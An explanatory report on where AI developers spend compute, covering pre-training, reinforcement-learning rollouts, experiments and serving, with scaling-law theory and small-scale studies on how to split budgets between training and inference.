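# Where AI scaling investment goes: language pre-training, other kinds of model, and inference compute

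## What computing power is spent on in an AI company

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) need very large amounts of computing power, or compute. It comes from data centres full of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which the companies own or rent by the hour. People in the field measure compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP), chip-hours, money or electrical power. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to the research group Epoch AI.

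A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Nearly everything a company does with such a model is either a training update or inference. In a training update, the computer runs text through the model, measures the error in the output, works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to it, and changes the parameters slightly. In inference, the parameters stay fixed and the computer runs the model to produce output one token at a time.

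*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes a popular picture in which a company trains a model, then runs it for customers (inference). This picture leaves out most of what happens before a model has a name, as well as the inference used during training.

### From trial runs to a base model

The AI company Reflection published its language model Beam in November 2026, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows its development from start to finish. Work began with trial runs. The developers built a ladder of small models, from about 300 million to 6 billion parameters, and tried every proposed change to the design or the data on the ladder before they trusted it at full size. (Beam has 501 billion parameters, but only about 23 billion take part in processing any one token, and the ladder leads up to this smaller number.)

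A trial run trains a model with a proposed change on a small share of the training text. The model's prediction error is then used to decide whether to adopt the change. To make the errors comparable, Reflection fitted the curve L = aC^b + c to the results of the unchanged design, where L is the error, C is the training compute and c is the error that would remain however much compute was used. The curve shows how much compute the unchanged design would have needed to match the new result. If a change reaches an error with 100 units of compute that the unchanged design would have needed 120 to reach, its "compute efficiency" is 1.2. Reflection treated differences under 5% as noise.

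Developing a model involves many small training runs, which together can use more computing power than the final training runs. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Of 8.3 million hours, 82% went on experiments, failed runs and other development, and 18% went on the final training runs that produced the released models. The term "R&D compute" covers both.

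Preparing the data takes compute too. Reflection ran a text-recognition model over a large collection of PDF documents, and used a strong language model to grade several hundred thousand web documents so that a smaller program could learn to filter the rest. The Olmo developers used 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training, and to filter out practice problems that were already too easy. Morrison and colleagues count those hours separately from the 8.3 million because they came from a different type of chip and are not directly comparable. Running models in these ways is inference because it does not change them, although its only purpose is to build another model.

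Pre-training comes next and is usually the longest stage. Beam's input was 23.8 trillion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific writing, of which about 14 trillion were distinct and the rest repeats. The model predicts each next token, and training updates correct its predictions. This took just under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs. The resulting base model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Mid-training, a shorter stage, applies the same computation to more selective material. Reflection used it partly to extend the length of text that Beam can handle to a million tokens. Both stages consist almost entirely of training updates.

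### Why reinforcement learning is mostly inference

To turn a base model into an assistant, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a fixed set of example answers. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), which uses data that the model generates during training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes RL as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating.

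The system draws a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems or faulty programs to repair. The current model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each task. A checker scores the rollouts by comparing the answer with a known one, running the code against tests, or having another model judge the response. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that weights each rollout by how far its score lies above or below the average for the same task. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and three of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.375, so each success gets a weight of +0.625 and each failure −0.375, and the update makes the successful sequences of tokens more probable and the others less so. The loop then repeats with the updated model.

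Only the change to the parameters is a training update. Generating the rollouts is inference, and so is judging them when a model does the judging. Inference tends to use more compute than the updates because the model generates each rollout token by token, and reasoning rollouts are long. Those for the Olmo 3 reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The method also needs a group of attempts at every task, and if all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers also can't simply collect a stock of rollouts and reuse it, because each update slightly changes the model.

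When each RL update waits for its rollouts to finish, the rollouts take roughly 70% to over 90% of the time, according to measurements cited by Gholipour and colleagues. In their own test, which used shorter answers, the figure was 49%. For Beam, Reflection set aside up to 8,576 GPUs for inference during RL and 1,920 for the updates. The smaller RL runs in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) also used more GPUs for rollouts than for updates, 16 compared with 8.

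The ratio of rollouts to updates depends heavily on the unit. By Morrison and colleagues' figures, rollouts for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took 2.5 times as many GPU-hours as updates but about seven times as much electricity, because the chips assigned to updates were idle about 75% of the time. Ettinger and colleagues put the ratio of compute in actual use at about 5 to 1 for the same model and 14 to 1 for the smaller one. The figure of 5 is rough, and the idle time they report would imply a higher one.

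Morrison and colleagues consider generating rollouts functionally identical to running a model for the public. Gholipour and colleagues write that the software is the same, but they describe two problems that don't arise when a model answers a customer's query: the slowest rollouts can delay the next update, and the update goes wrong if the probabilities computed during generation don't match those in the training software.

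### Release and daily use

After testing, the company releases the model and begins serving it, which means running it for customers and free users. The model's parameters stay fixed while it answers questions and carries out tasks. A training run ends, but serving continues, and the compute it takes grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. Developers therefore work hard to make each token cheaper. Reflection, for example, uses less precise arithmetic and a small helper model that drafts tokens for Beam to check.

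The company's own staff also use the model. An engineer may set an agent, a model that carries out a long task with software tools, to write code for the next training run or analyse an experiment. The computation is the same as for a customer's request, so it counts as inference, but its purpose is research. Testing partly trained models is also inference done for research. Ettinger and colleagues found that testing took a larger proportion of compute in the later stages of training, partly because reasoning models write long answers to test questions.

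Published breakdowns of compute seldom list internal agents separately, but AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, does. It projects that by 2027 a leading company would use 5–10% of its compute to run AI agents that do research, 35% for their experiments and 20% to generate synthetic data. This breakdown is a guess about a future company and is useful here mainly for its categories.

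### Two ways of dividing the total

One can divide compute by what it is for, research or customers, or by what kind of computation it is. The two divisions cross.

| Purpose | Training updates | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Trial runs, pre-training, fine-tuning, the update step of RL | Rollouts, synthetic data, tests of unfinished models, internal research agents |
| Customers | Little: mainly adapting a model to one customer's data | Customer queries, including those of free users |

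The confusion arises in the table's right-hand column. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) separates "inference-at-deployment", which improves the answer to a user's request, from "inference-during-training", which produces data for training a model. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) builds on this distinction in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. The distinction leaves out some uses, such as an internal agent that writes research code, which doesn't answer a customer and may not produce training data. Some uses also fit neither row of the table, such as a company lawyer drafting a contract with the model.

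Company figures mostly classify computing by its purpose. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference and $5 billion on R&D in 2024. "Inference" here appears to mean serving, and the $5 billion would include the cost of rollouts. A chip designer who asks how much of the world's AI computing is inference would want to count rollouts as inference. Both ways of counting are valid, but they could give very different percentages for the same company.

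### How the question arose

The debate over a shift away from pre-training dates from late 2024. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure Ord cites, that the compute used to pre-train language models grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI raised its training compute around 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, its main series of models, until GPT-5 broke the pattern.

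On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first of the reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. A chart in the announcement showed that o1's score on a difficult mathematics test could be raised without a larger pre-training run, either by using more compute for reinforcement learning or by letting the model use more compute on each question.

Two months later, news sites reported that pre-training was producing smaller gains than before. The Information, a technology news site, wrote on 9 November that OpenAI was changing strategy because its GPT models were improving more slowly, and TechCrunch then reported diminishing returns across the leading companies. A common explanation was that developers were running out of good text. *Large Language Model Inference Acceleration* (2024), a survey of hardware for running models, compared data to a fossil fuel,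 said that the age of pre-training would end because the supply of data was not growing, and named o1's approach as the way forward.

Ord's later account is more cautious about the cause. He writes that the statistical laws linking compute to prediction error may still have held, while companies lost the ability to exploit them by scaling up quickly. He still thought an era was closing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, presented the same events in January 2025 as a continuation, with RL as a new type of scaling added to the training process. These accounts mostly concern how much extra pre-training improved models at the time, which is weak evidence about budgets. A company may keep paying for smaller gains if they are still worth the price, or if it expects better data and methods to make the gains larger again.

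### Three claims about where the money goes

Talk of a shift in AI investment runs together three claims that could be true or false separately.

One claim is that spending is moving from pre-training to RL. Both are research, so this could happen without changing the split between research and serving. Beam fits the claim, since it used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of RL, well above the number used for pre-training, which took about as long. Olmo 3 fits less well. Counting all experiments, RL took 17% of its GPU-hours and pre-training took nearly half. Two projects with different aims cannot show a trend, but they do show how widely developers can differ in the way they divide compute between pre-training and RL.

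Another claim, that money is moving from training to inference, can mean two things. If "inference" means serving customers, the evidence has to come from what companies spend on running models for them. If it means any computation that runs a model to generate outputs, a move from pre-training to RL is enough to make the claim true, even for a company with no customers, because RL generates many outputs during training.

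Under either claim, spending on pre-training can rise even as its share of compute falls. If a company triples its compute budget and halves the share for pre-training, it spends 50% more on pre-training than before.

The remaining claim is that money moves from language to other modalities, or kinds of data, such as video, robot movements or protein sequences. This claim applies to every category in the table, because a video model also has trial runs, pre-training and users. A company that spent its next billion dollars pre-training a video model would be moving away from language but still investing in pre-training.

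## How theory says a budget should be divided between training and use

A company that wants better answers from a language model can pay for more training before release, or for more computation on each request afterwards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the two as alternative uses of one budget. It counts reinforcement learning rollouts as training.

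### What a token costs

To process a token, a language model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, meaning each parameter used for that token. Serving a model with N active parameters therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token. Training takes about three times as much per token, because it also requires tracing the error backwards through the model, which takes about twice as much computation as running the model forwards. A training run on D tokens thus takes about 6ND FLOP.

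Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Serving each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so serving overtakes training after 45 trillion tokens. The size of the model cancels out, so for any model serving overtakes training once the number of tokens served passes three times the number of training tokens. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once put the company's output at about 100 billion tokens a day, according to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. At that rate the example model would reach 45 trillion tokens after 450 days.

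These formulas leave out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the tokens before it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) includes it, adding compute for each generated token in proportion to the length of the text so far. If the example model had 100 layers and an attention width of 10,000, attention would add 2 million FLOP per generated token for each token of preceding text. That is negligible in a short conversation, but it doubles the compute per generated token once the text reaches 100,000 tokens. The 2N rule therefore understates the compute needed for long reasoning and for agents that read large amounts of material.

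### The Chinchilla rule and overtraining

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked out how to divide a fixed training budget between a larger model and more data. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the curve L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the model's prediction error, or loss. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the error added by having too few parameters (N) and too little data (D).

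With 6ND fixed, a 1% increase in N requires a cut of about 1% in D. The best split is the point at which the benefit of the larger model just cancels the harm from the lost data. Because the fitted exponents α and β are similar, N and D should both grow roughly as the square root of compute, so a hundredfold budget calls for a model ten times as large and ten times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter. (Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a later correction to about 25.)

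DeepMind tested the rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to *How Small Can 6G Reason* (2026), it outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large and used the same training compute. Chinchilla also needed less compute to run, but that was a side effect, because the rule doesn't factor in use after training.

In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) fixed the quality of the model and looked for the N and D that minimise the total compute for training and serving, which is 6ND plus 2N for every token served. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 13 billion parameters and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Serving them would take 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on more data can reach the same quality, and serving then takes 2.8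 × 10^22 FLOP. The extra training takes about 0.7 × 10^22 FLOP, so the net saving is 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 17% of the total.

Overtraining means training a model on more data than would be cheapest for its quality if training were the only cost. The more use a company expects, the more it should overtrain. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model when serving 10 trillion tokens, Sardana and colleagues recommend training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28% overall. Heavy expected use is therefore a reason to spend more on pre-training a model of a given quality, even though the model is smaller.

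Developers have trained models that are much smaller than the Chinchilla rule prescribes, on much more data. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, had about 1,900 training tokens per parameter, nearly a hundred times the rule's figure. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the ratio of published models' actual size to the size the rule prescribes for their training compute has fallen each year to about 0.58 times its value the year before.

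The case for small models is stronger when measured in dollars than in FLOP. Chips run at perhaps 40–60% of their theoretical speed in training, but Sardana and colleagues cite figures as low as 1% for generating text, because tokens are generated one at a time and the chips sit idle until data arrives from memory. For 2 trillion served tokens, a Chinchilla-style model with 70 billion parameters needs only 1.3% more FLOP than the equally good model that needs the fewest, but it costs 36% more than the equally good model that is cheapest. The 1% figure dates from 2022 and describes an unfavourable case, and the cost gap depends heavily on how busy a company keeps its serving chips.

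Developers have another reason to overtrain if they plan to run the model several times on each question. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) chose model size, training data and number of attempts together. They measured success by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. In one comparison, two models had the same training budget and the same inference budget, so the one with 37 million parameters could make about 27 attempts while the one with 455 million could make two. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the small model succeeded 49.9% of the time and the larger one 27.3%. All 106 models in the experiment had fewer than a billion parameters. Pass@k also favours many attempts by a small model, because it credits a correct attempt even if nobody could pick it out from the wrong ones.

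Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and found that loss kept falling with more data, up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, although only their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was trained that far. Extra data helped less at these extremes than a curve fitted to ordinary training runs would predict. A small model's loss may also keep falling without ever reaching that of a larger model. In the Chinchilla formula, unlimited data removes the penalty for limited data but not the penalty for having few parameters. With the original coefficients, a model below about a tenth of the Chinchilla-optimal size can't match the optimal model's loss on any amount of data. Other estimates put the limit at around 30% of the optimal size.

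### The argument for comparable spending

Overtraining is one of several ways to trade training compute for inference compute. Epoch AI concluded from these tradeoffs that a company should spend roughly similar amounts on training and on serving.

Suppose that performance depends on T^a × v^b, where T is the compute used to train the model, v is the compute used on each query, and a and b measure how much each contributes. A company that expects n queries pays T + nv in total. If it raises T by 1%, it can lower v by about a/b per cent without any loss of performance. The extra training costs 1% of T, and the saving on queries is a/b per cent of nv. While the saving is larger than the cost, the company should go on moving money into training, and if it is smaller the company should move money the other way. Total cost is lowest where they are equal:

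T/(nv) = a/b

If a and b are equal, spending on training and serving should be equal too. A company that spends $1bn on training and $9bn on serving could triple its training spending to $3bn and cut the compute per query to a third, which would reduce serving to $3bn. Performance would stay the same, and total spending would fall from $10bn to $6bn. If a is twice b, training should get two-thirds of the money. Epoch AI checks this case with a budget of 300 zettaFLOP (a zettaFLOP is 10^21 FLOP). Starting from an even split, a small shift towards training gives the same performance for a total of about 283 zettaFLOP. Starting from 200 for training and 100 for inference, a further shift towards training raises the total needed.

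The ratio a/b doesn't depend on the number of queries, so growing use gives a company no reason to lower training's share of the budget, provided it can still substitute one kind of compute for the other. For example, if a equals b and demand grows tenfold, a company that keeps performance constant should multiply its spending on training and on serving by about 3.2 each, the square root of ten.

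Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* argues that because a single training run can serve any number of copies of a model, output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is total inference compute, T is training compute and c is around 1. Doubling inference compute doubles the number of copies, and doubling training compute makes each copy about twice as productive. A company that doubles both gets about four times the output for twice the compute, which is a reason to raise them together.

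If a budget is split equally between training and serving, most of the computation would still be inference if reinforcement learning is a large part of training. For example, if half of the training compute T goes on generating rollouts, inference makes up 75% of all the computation. The formula also does not determine how to divide T between pre-training and reinforcement learning, which is a matter for experiments.

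### Estimating the exchange rate

The prediction depends on a/b, the number of orders of magnitude by which inference compute can fall for each order of magnitude added to training. Epoch AI took its evidence from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which estimates how far several techniques can trade one kind of compute for the other. Dividing a technique's inference range by its training range gives a rough a/b.

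| Technique | Range in training compute (orders of magnitude) | Range in inference compute (orders of magnitude) | Implied a/b | Implied training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 37% |
| Pruning: removing the least useful parameters and retraining | about 1 | about 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Searching ahead in a board game | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 | 50% |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 59% |
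| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 2 | 67% |

These ratios are averages over a range, but the best split depends on the rate at which training and inference compute substitute for each other at the point where a company operates, and that rate varies across the range. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that saving one order of magnitude of compute on either training or inference requires somewhat more than one extra order of magnitude on the other, which moves the best split towards the middle. The evidence on pruning comes from image models and the evidence on search from the board game Hex, so neither is a close guide to chatbots.

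In a check on recent language models, Ruiloba Portilla estimated that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes "roughly 1.4" orders of magnitude more inference compute. The figure seems somewhat lower for one science test, where models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300. That is 14 times as many tokens, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. If the models with less training were also smaller, they used less compute per token, so the difference in FLOP would be lower still, perhaps below one order of magnitude.

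All these values put training's share between a third and two-thirds. For either side to outspend the other tenfold, a/b would have to be below 0.1 or above 10, and none of the values is close to either. The theory is much less reliable for predicting smaller differences, because total cost changes little near the minimum. In the example with $3bn on each side, a company that instead spent $2bn on training and $4.5bn on serving would get the same performance for only 8% more in total. A company could easily accept that to release a model sooner, so a measured ratio of one to two would not be evidence against the theory.

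### Models simple enough to solve

Estimates of a and b describe past systems but don't explain why extra inference helps or when it stops helping. Several theorists have tried to explain both with models simple enough to solve by algebra.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues model a task as a chain of skills that a language model must apply in the right order. At each step, the model may choose the wrong skill, or choose the right one and apply it badly, and each step uses a fixed number of tokens. A task with ten skills takes 20 steps on average if each step succeeds with probability one half, and 100 if the probability is one in ten. Better training raises this probability, so the model needs fewer steps. Extra steps can make up for weaker training unless the probability for a needed skill is zero. The basic version favors inference by assuming that the model never loses its earlier progress, has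 no limit on the length of its text, and has a perfect checker to choose among its attempts.

Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, studies how training changes the value of extra attempts. The analysis uses a linear model fitted on top of fixed features, with examples that vary in difficulty and include a few very hard ones. The proportion of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as 1/k^β, so doubling the attempts halves the failures when β = 1 and cuts them to a quarter when β = 2. β is low when the model has been trained on few examples, rises as training reduces the average error, and levels off at a limit set by the difficulty of the problems.

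The company should favour training while β is still rising, because training then reduces errors directly and also makes every later attempt more effective. Once β has levelled off, the company should put relatively more into attempts. Levi found the same rise and levelling-off in an image-labelling task and in a small language model that learned school mathematics from a larger one. The limit on β is fixed only for a given model design, so the point at which to stop favouring training moves if a better design also makes hard problems easier.

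Levi assumes a perfect checker, as do Ellis-Mohr and colleagues. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) instead study a model that produces k answers to a numerical problem and an imperfect judge that scores them. If the judge is accurate and always picks the best-scoring answer, the squared error falls as 1/k², so doubling the attempts cuts it to a quarter. When training data is already plentiful, adding attempts reduces error much more than adding data, though the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. With a poor judge, adding attempts beyond some best number makes the chosen answer worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the judge scores highly.

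Halder and Pehlevan also saw this turning point in a real language model, when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered school mathematics questions and another small model, given a simple prompt, judged the answers. With a judge trained to check each step of the reasoning, error kept falling almost steadily with more attempts, though at a different rate from that in the linear model.

Together, these models imply that money is better spent on inference when training has already supplied the needed skills and right answers can be told from wrong ones, as when a program can be run against tests. They imply that it is better spent on training for harder problems and for work that is difficult to check. The models describe performance on a problem, so they are relevant to a and b. The number of customers enters them only through the price of an attempt.

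### Where the assumptions give way

The equal-spending argument assumes that n, the number of queries, is known in advance, but a company pays for training before it knows the demand. Sardana and colleagues state that their method requires a forecast, and Epoch AI lists perfect foresight among its simplifications. The cost of a wrong forecast is moderate. If a company spends $3bn on training, expects to spend $3bn on serving, and demand turns out three times as high as expected, it pays $12bn in total. With perfect foresight, it would have spent about $5.2bn on each and saved some 13%. The error has a more visible effect on the ratio of training to serving spending, which becomes one to three instead of the planned one to one.

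Growth distorts a single year's figures in the opposite direction. Suppose a company's spending on serving triples every year, and it trains each model the year before serving it. If it plans to spend equally on training and serving each model, this year's training bill equals next year's serving bill, which is three times this year's serving bill. Its accounts for this year would show 75% going to training. Falling prices complicate the comparison further. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that a company pays for inference again with each use, but that the cost of reaching a given level of capability drops quickly. A dollar set aside for serving next year will probably buy more computation than a dollar spent on training today.

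Demand also depends on how good the model is. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) accounts for this by considering a monopolist that faces the usual 6ND and 2N costs and sells to customers who each buy only if the model is good enough for their purposes. Training then raises profit by attracting customers as well as by making inference cheaper. In this setup, the recent growth in training spending is consistent with maximum profit only if customers' willingness to pay barely declines as quality rises, and only if data is not the limiting factor. With a fixed supply of data, there is a best model size, and cheaper chips reduce the cost of training it, so the best training budget falls. The theory can't be used to study overtraining, because it assumes that quality depends on whichever is scarcer, parameters or data, and so extra data never improves a small model.

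*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) observes that once a company has paid for training, it has a strong incentive to spread the cost over as many users as possible. It may do so through several models, since a better method of filtering data improves every model the company trains afterwards, and a large model can be used to train several smaller ones. If training and serving should cost the same, $3bn of such work looks three times too expensive for one product that costs $1bn to serve, but exactly right for three such products that all benefit from it.

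The formula has no term for experiments. T covers the training of the model that customers use, but most R&D compute may go to trial runs and abandoned models, as it did for Olmo 3. If performance also rises with experimental compute X, as X^e, the cheapest division of spending between experiments, training and serving is e : a : b. If e, a and b are equal, R&D would take two-thirds of the budget and serving one-third. Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates don't include a value for e, which may differ between companies. Epoch AI suggests that a company able to learn from leading competitors should need fewer experiments, but finds that only one of the two Chinese companies it examined, MiniMax and Z.ai, fits that pattern. So if a company spends much more on R&D than on serving, its accounts alone are not enough to tell whether it is following the theory.

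The most serious difficulty is that training compute can be traded for inference compute only over a limited range. Villalobos and Atkinson expect a single technique to save about one order of magnitude, and combinations to save two or three, because similar techniques interfere with each other. Epoch AI considers this limit the most likely reason its conclusion would fail. Suppose the company spending $3bn each on training and serving has already made its model as small and its answers as short as it can, and demand then grows tenfold. If the trade were still possible, the company would raise training and serving to about $9.5bn each. Without it, more training no longer makes queries cheaper, so the company spends $3bn on training and $30bn on serving.

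## Experiments on dividing training compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning

To find the best way to divide training compute between pre-training and RL, researchers have to train many models with different splits and compare them. Doing this with the largest language models would be far too expensive, so the evidence comes from small models, narrow tasks and algebra.

### A chess experiment

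*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, which used chess in place of language. The models read and write chess moves with a vocabulary of 81 tokens. In pre-training, a model learned to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. Supervised fine-tuning then taught it to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, much as a reasoning model does. In RL, it attempted chess puzzles, scoring 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

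The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and saved copies at various points in pre-training. They gave each copy the same fine-tuning and then RL, for a total of 36 runs. For the same total budget, an early copy leaves more compute for RL than a late one, so comparing the scores shows which split works best. The main measure was pass@1, the success rate with a single attempt.

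With small budgets, nearly all the compute should go to pre-training, because extra RL could not make up for a weak starting model. The best RL share rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. Shen and colleagues also fitted a formula to all the model sizes together. The formula puts the best RL share at about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model first becomes the best choice, and about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model does.

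The formula is R = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C/C_ref), where R is the pass@1 score, L is the loss after pre-training, C is the RL compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term rises as the loss falls. The factor g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and it is larger for models pre-trained on more tokens. More pre-training therefore raises both the score at a given amount of RL compute and the gain from further RL.

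The best RL share seems to rise because, under the formula, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about the same amount to the score, while each tenfold increase in pre-training data reduces the loss by less than the one before. The predicted score changes little near the best split, so the RL share need not be exactly 28%, but the range of near-best splits moves towards RL as the budget grows.

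The result depends on the measure. On pass@16, which allows 16 attempts at each puzzle, RL barely helped the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse. More pre-training was often a better use of the same compute. A developer who can easily check many attempts would therefore want to spend a smaller share of compute on RL than one who needs the first answer to be right.

RL's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or chip time. Shen and colleagues count 10N FLOP for each token of a rollout: 2N to generate it, 2N to run an unchanged reference model that keeps the trained model from drifting too far, and 6N for the update. Generation is a fifth of this total, but it takes a much larger share of the chip time because chips generate text inefficiently. If RL takes 28% of the FLOP, pre-training takes the rest, and chips run at a tenth of their usual speed when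 generating, RL would take about 52% of the chip time. A company that pays for chips by the hour could therefore follow the chess result and still spend more on RL than on pre-training.

### An analytical model in which the RL share falls again

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about large budgets. It replaces the language model with single-layer networks simple enough to describe with equations. Pre-training finds the directions in the data that carry useful information, and finds them more accurately with more data. A second network then learns to use these directions to make a series of yes-or-no decisions. Supervised fine-tuning gives it a label for every decision, but some labels are wrong. RL gives it a reward only if all the decisions in a series are right.

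When a reward requires six correct two-way decisions, a network that guesses at random earns it once in 64 tries, and one that gets each decision right 90% of the time earns it in 53% of tries. RL therefore starts very slowly, and fine-tuning shortens the slow phase. Patel and colleagues searched for the split of compute among pre-training, fine-tuning and RL that gives the best final accuracy. Pre-training got the largest share in the best split. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose at first and then fell.

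The analytical model's results probably differ from the chess results mostly because fine-tuning is treated differently. Shen and colleagues gave every model the same fine-tuning, so any compute not spent on pre-training went to RL. In the analytical model, fine-tuning and RL share the remaining compute, and more fine-tuning raises the accuracy that RL eventually reaches. With pre-training held fixed, the best split shifted towards fine-tuning as the combined budget for the two stages grew, and towards RL as the labels became noisier.

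The analytical model also limits RL by freezing the features after pre-training, so no amount of RL can recover information that pre-training missed. In the chess experiment, RL could change the whole network. The chess formula also sets no upper limit on what RL can add, because Shen and colleagues fitted it to runs that were mostly still improving. It therefore could not have shown the gains from RL levelling off.

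Which of the two results applies to a company depends partly on the price of good examples. Patel and colleagues count the compute for fine-tuning but not the cost of obtaining correct labels, which makes fine-tuning look cheaper than it is. A company with a limited stock of expert solutions can't keep moving money into fine-tuning, so its position is closer to the chess experiment.

### S-shaped curves and ceilings

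The limit missing from the chess formula is central to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters that practised mathematics problems. As RL compute C increased, the success rate on 1,000 held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

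R₀ is the success rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For example, a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and B equal to 2 reaches 40% at C_mid, 56% with three times as much compute and 59.6% with ten times as much. Using a hundred times C_mid would add less than half a percentage point. The chess formula, which is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, approximates the steep middle of such a curve.

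Khatri and colleagues fitted one of these curves to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A developer can therefore estimate from a partial run whether more RL is worth the money. Comparing methods by their early scores alone can mislead, because some methods that improve quickly level off at lower scores.

The ceiling depends on the model, method and training problems, and developers can raise it. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it, although they slowed training at first. Many other adjustments mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

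A better starting model also raises the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues applied the same method to Llama-4 Scout, a larger model from Meta. It surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. The comparison leaves out pre-training compute, so it doesn't show that the larger model needed less compute overall. The chess experiment gives cleaner evidence because model size was constant across ten runs, at 20 million parameters. The estimated ceiling in these runs ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with lower pre-training loss generally had higher ceilings.

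A company whose model is well below its ceiling should therefore expect good returns from RL. If the model is close to its ceiling, the company should spend on raising the ceiling, which could mean more pre-training, better RL methods or new problems.

### Dividing compute within RL

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* by Wilhelm and Kao (2026) divides an RL compute budget into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the attempts. They trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and compared runs with roughly equal total FLOP. They updated only small add-on components, which kept the compute needed for training low.

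When simple rules scored the answers, the 3-billion-parameter model earned the highest reward with about 72% of the FLOP going to updates. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge, the best share for updates was about 44%. The judge takes about 14 billion FLOP to read a token, more than twice the 6 billion needed to generate it, so scoring used much of the compute. This may not fully explain the lower share, because the best share was still about 45% with an imitation of such a judge that took little compute.

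The best split also depended on the test. Runs with the most updating often had the highest accuracy on final answers, while runs with a middle setting scored best with a common judge of reasoning quality. These differences are weak evidence, since the best accuracies under the different scoring systems lay between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 questions, a gap that chance could easily produce. The change in the compute needed for scoring is more informative. Companies will probably need more inference for judging as they move RL to tasks that no simple rule can check.

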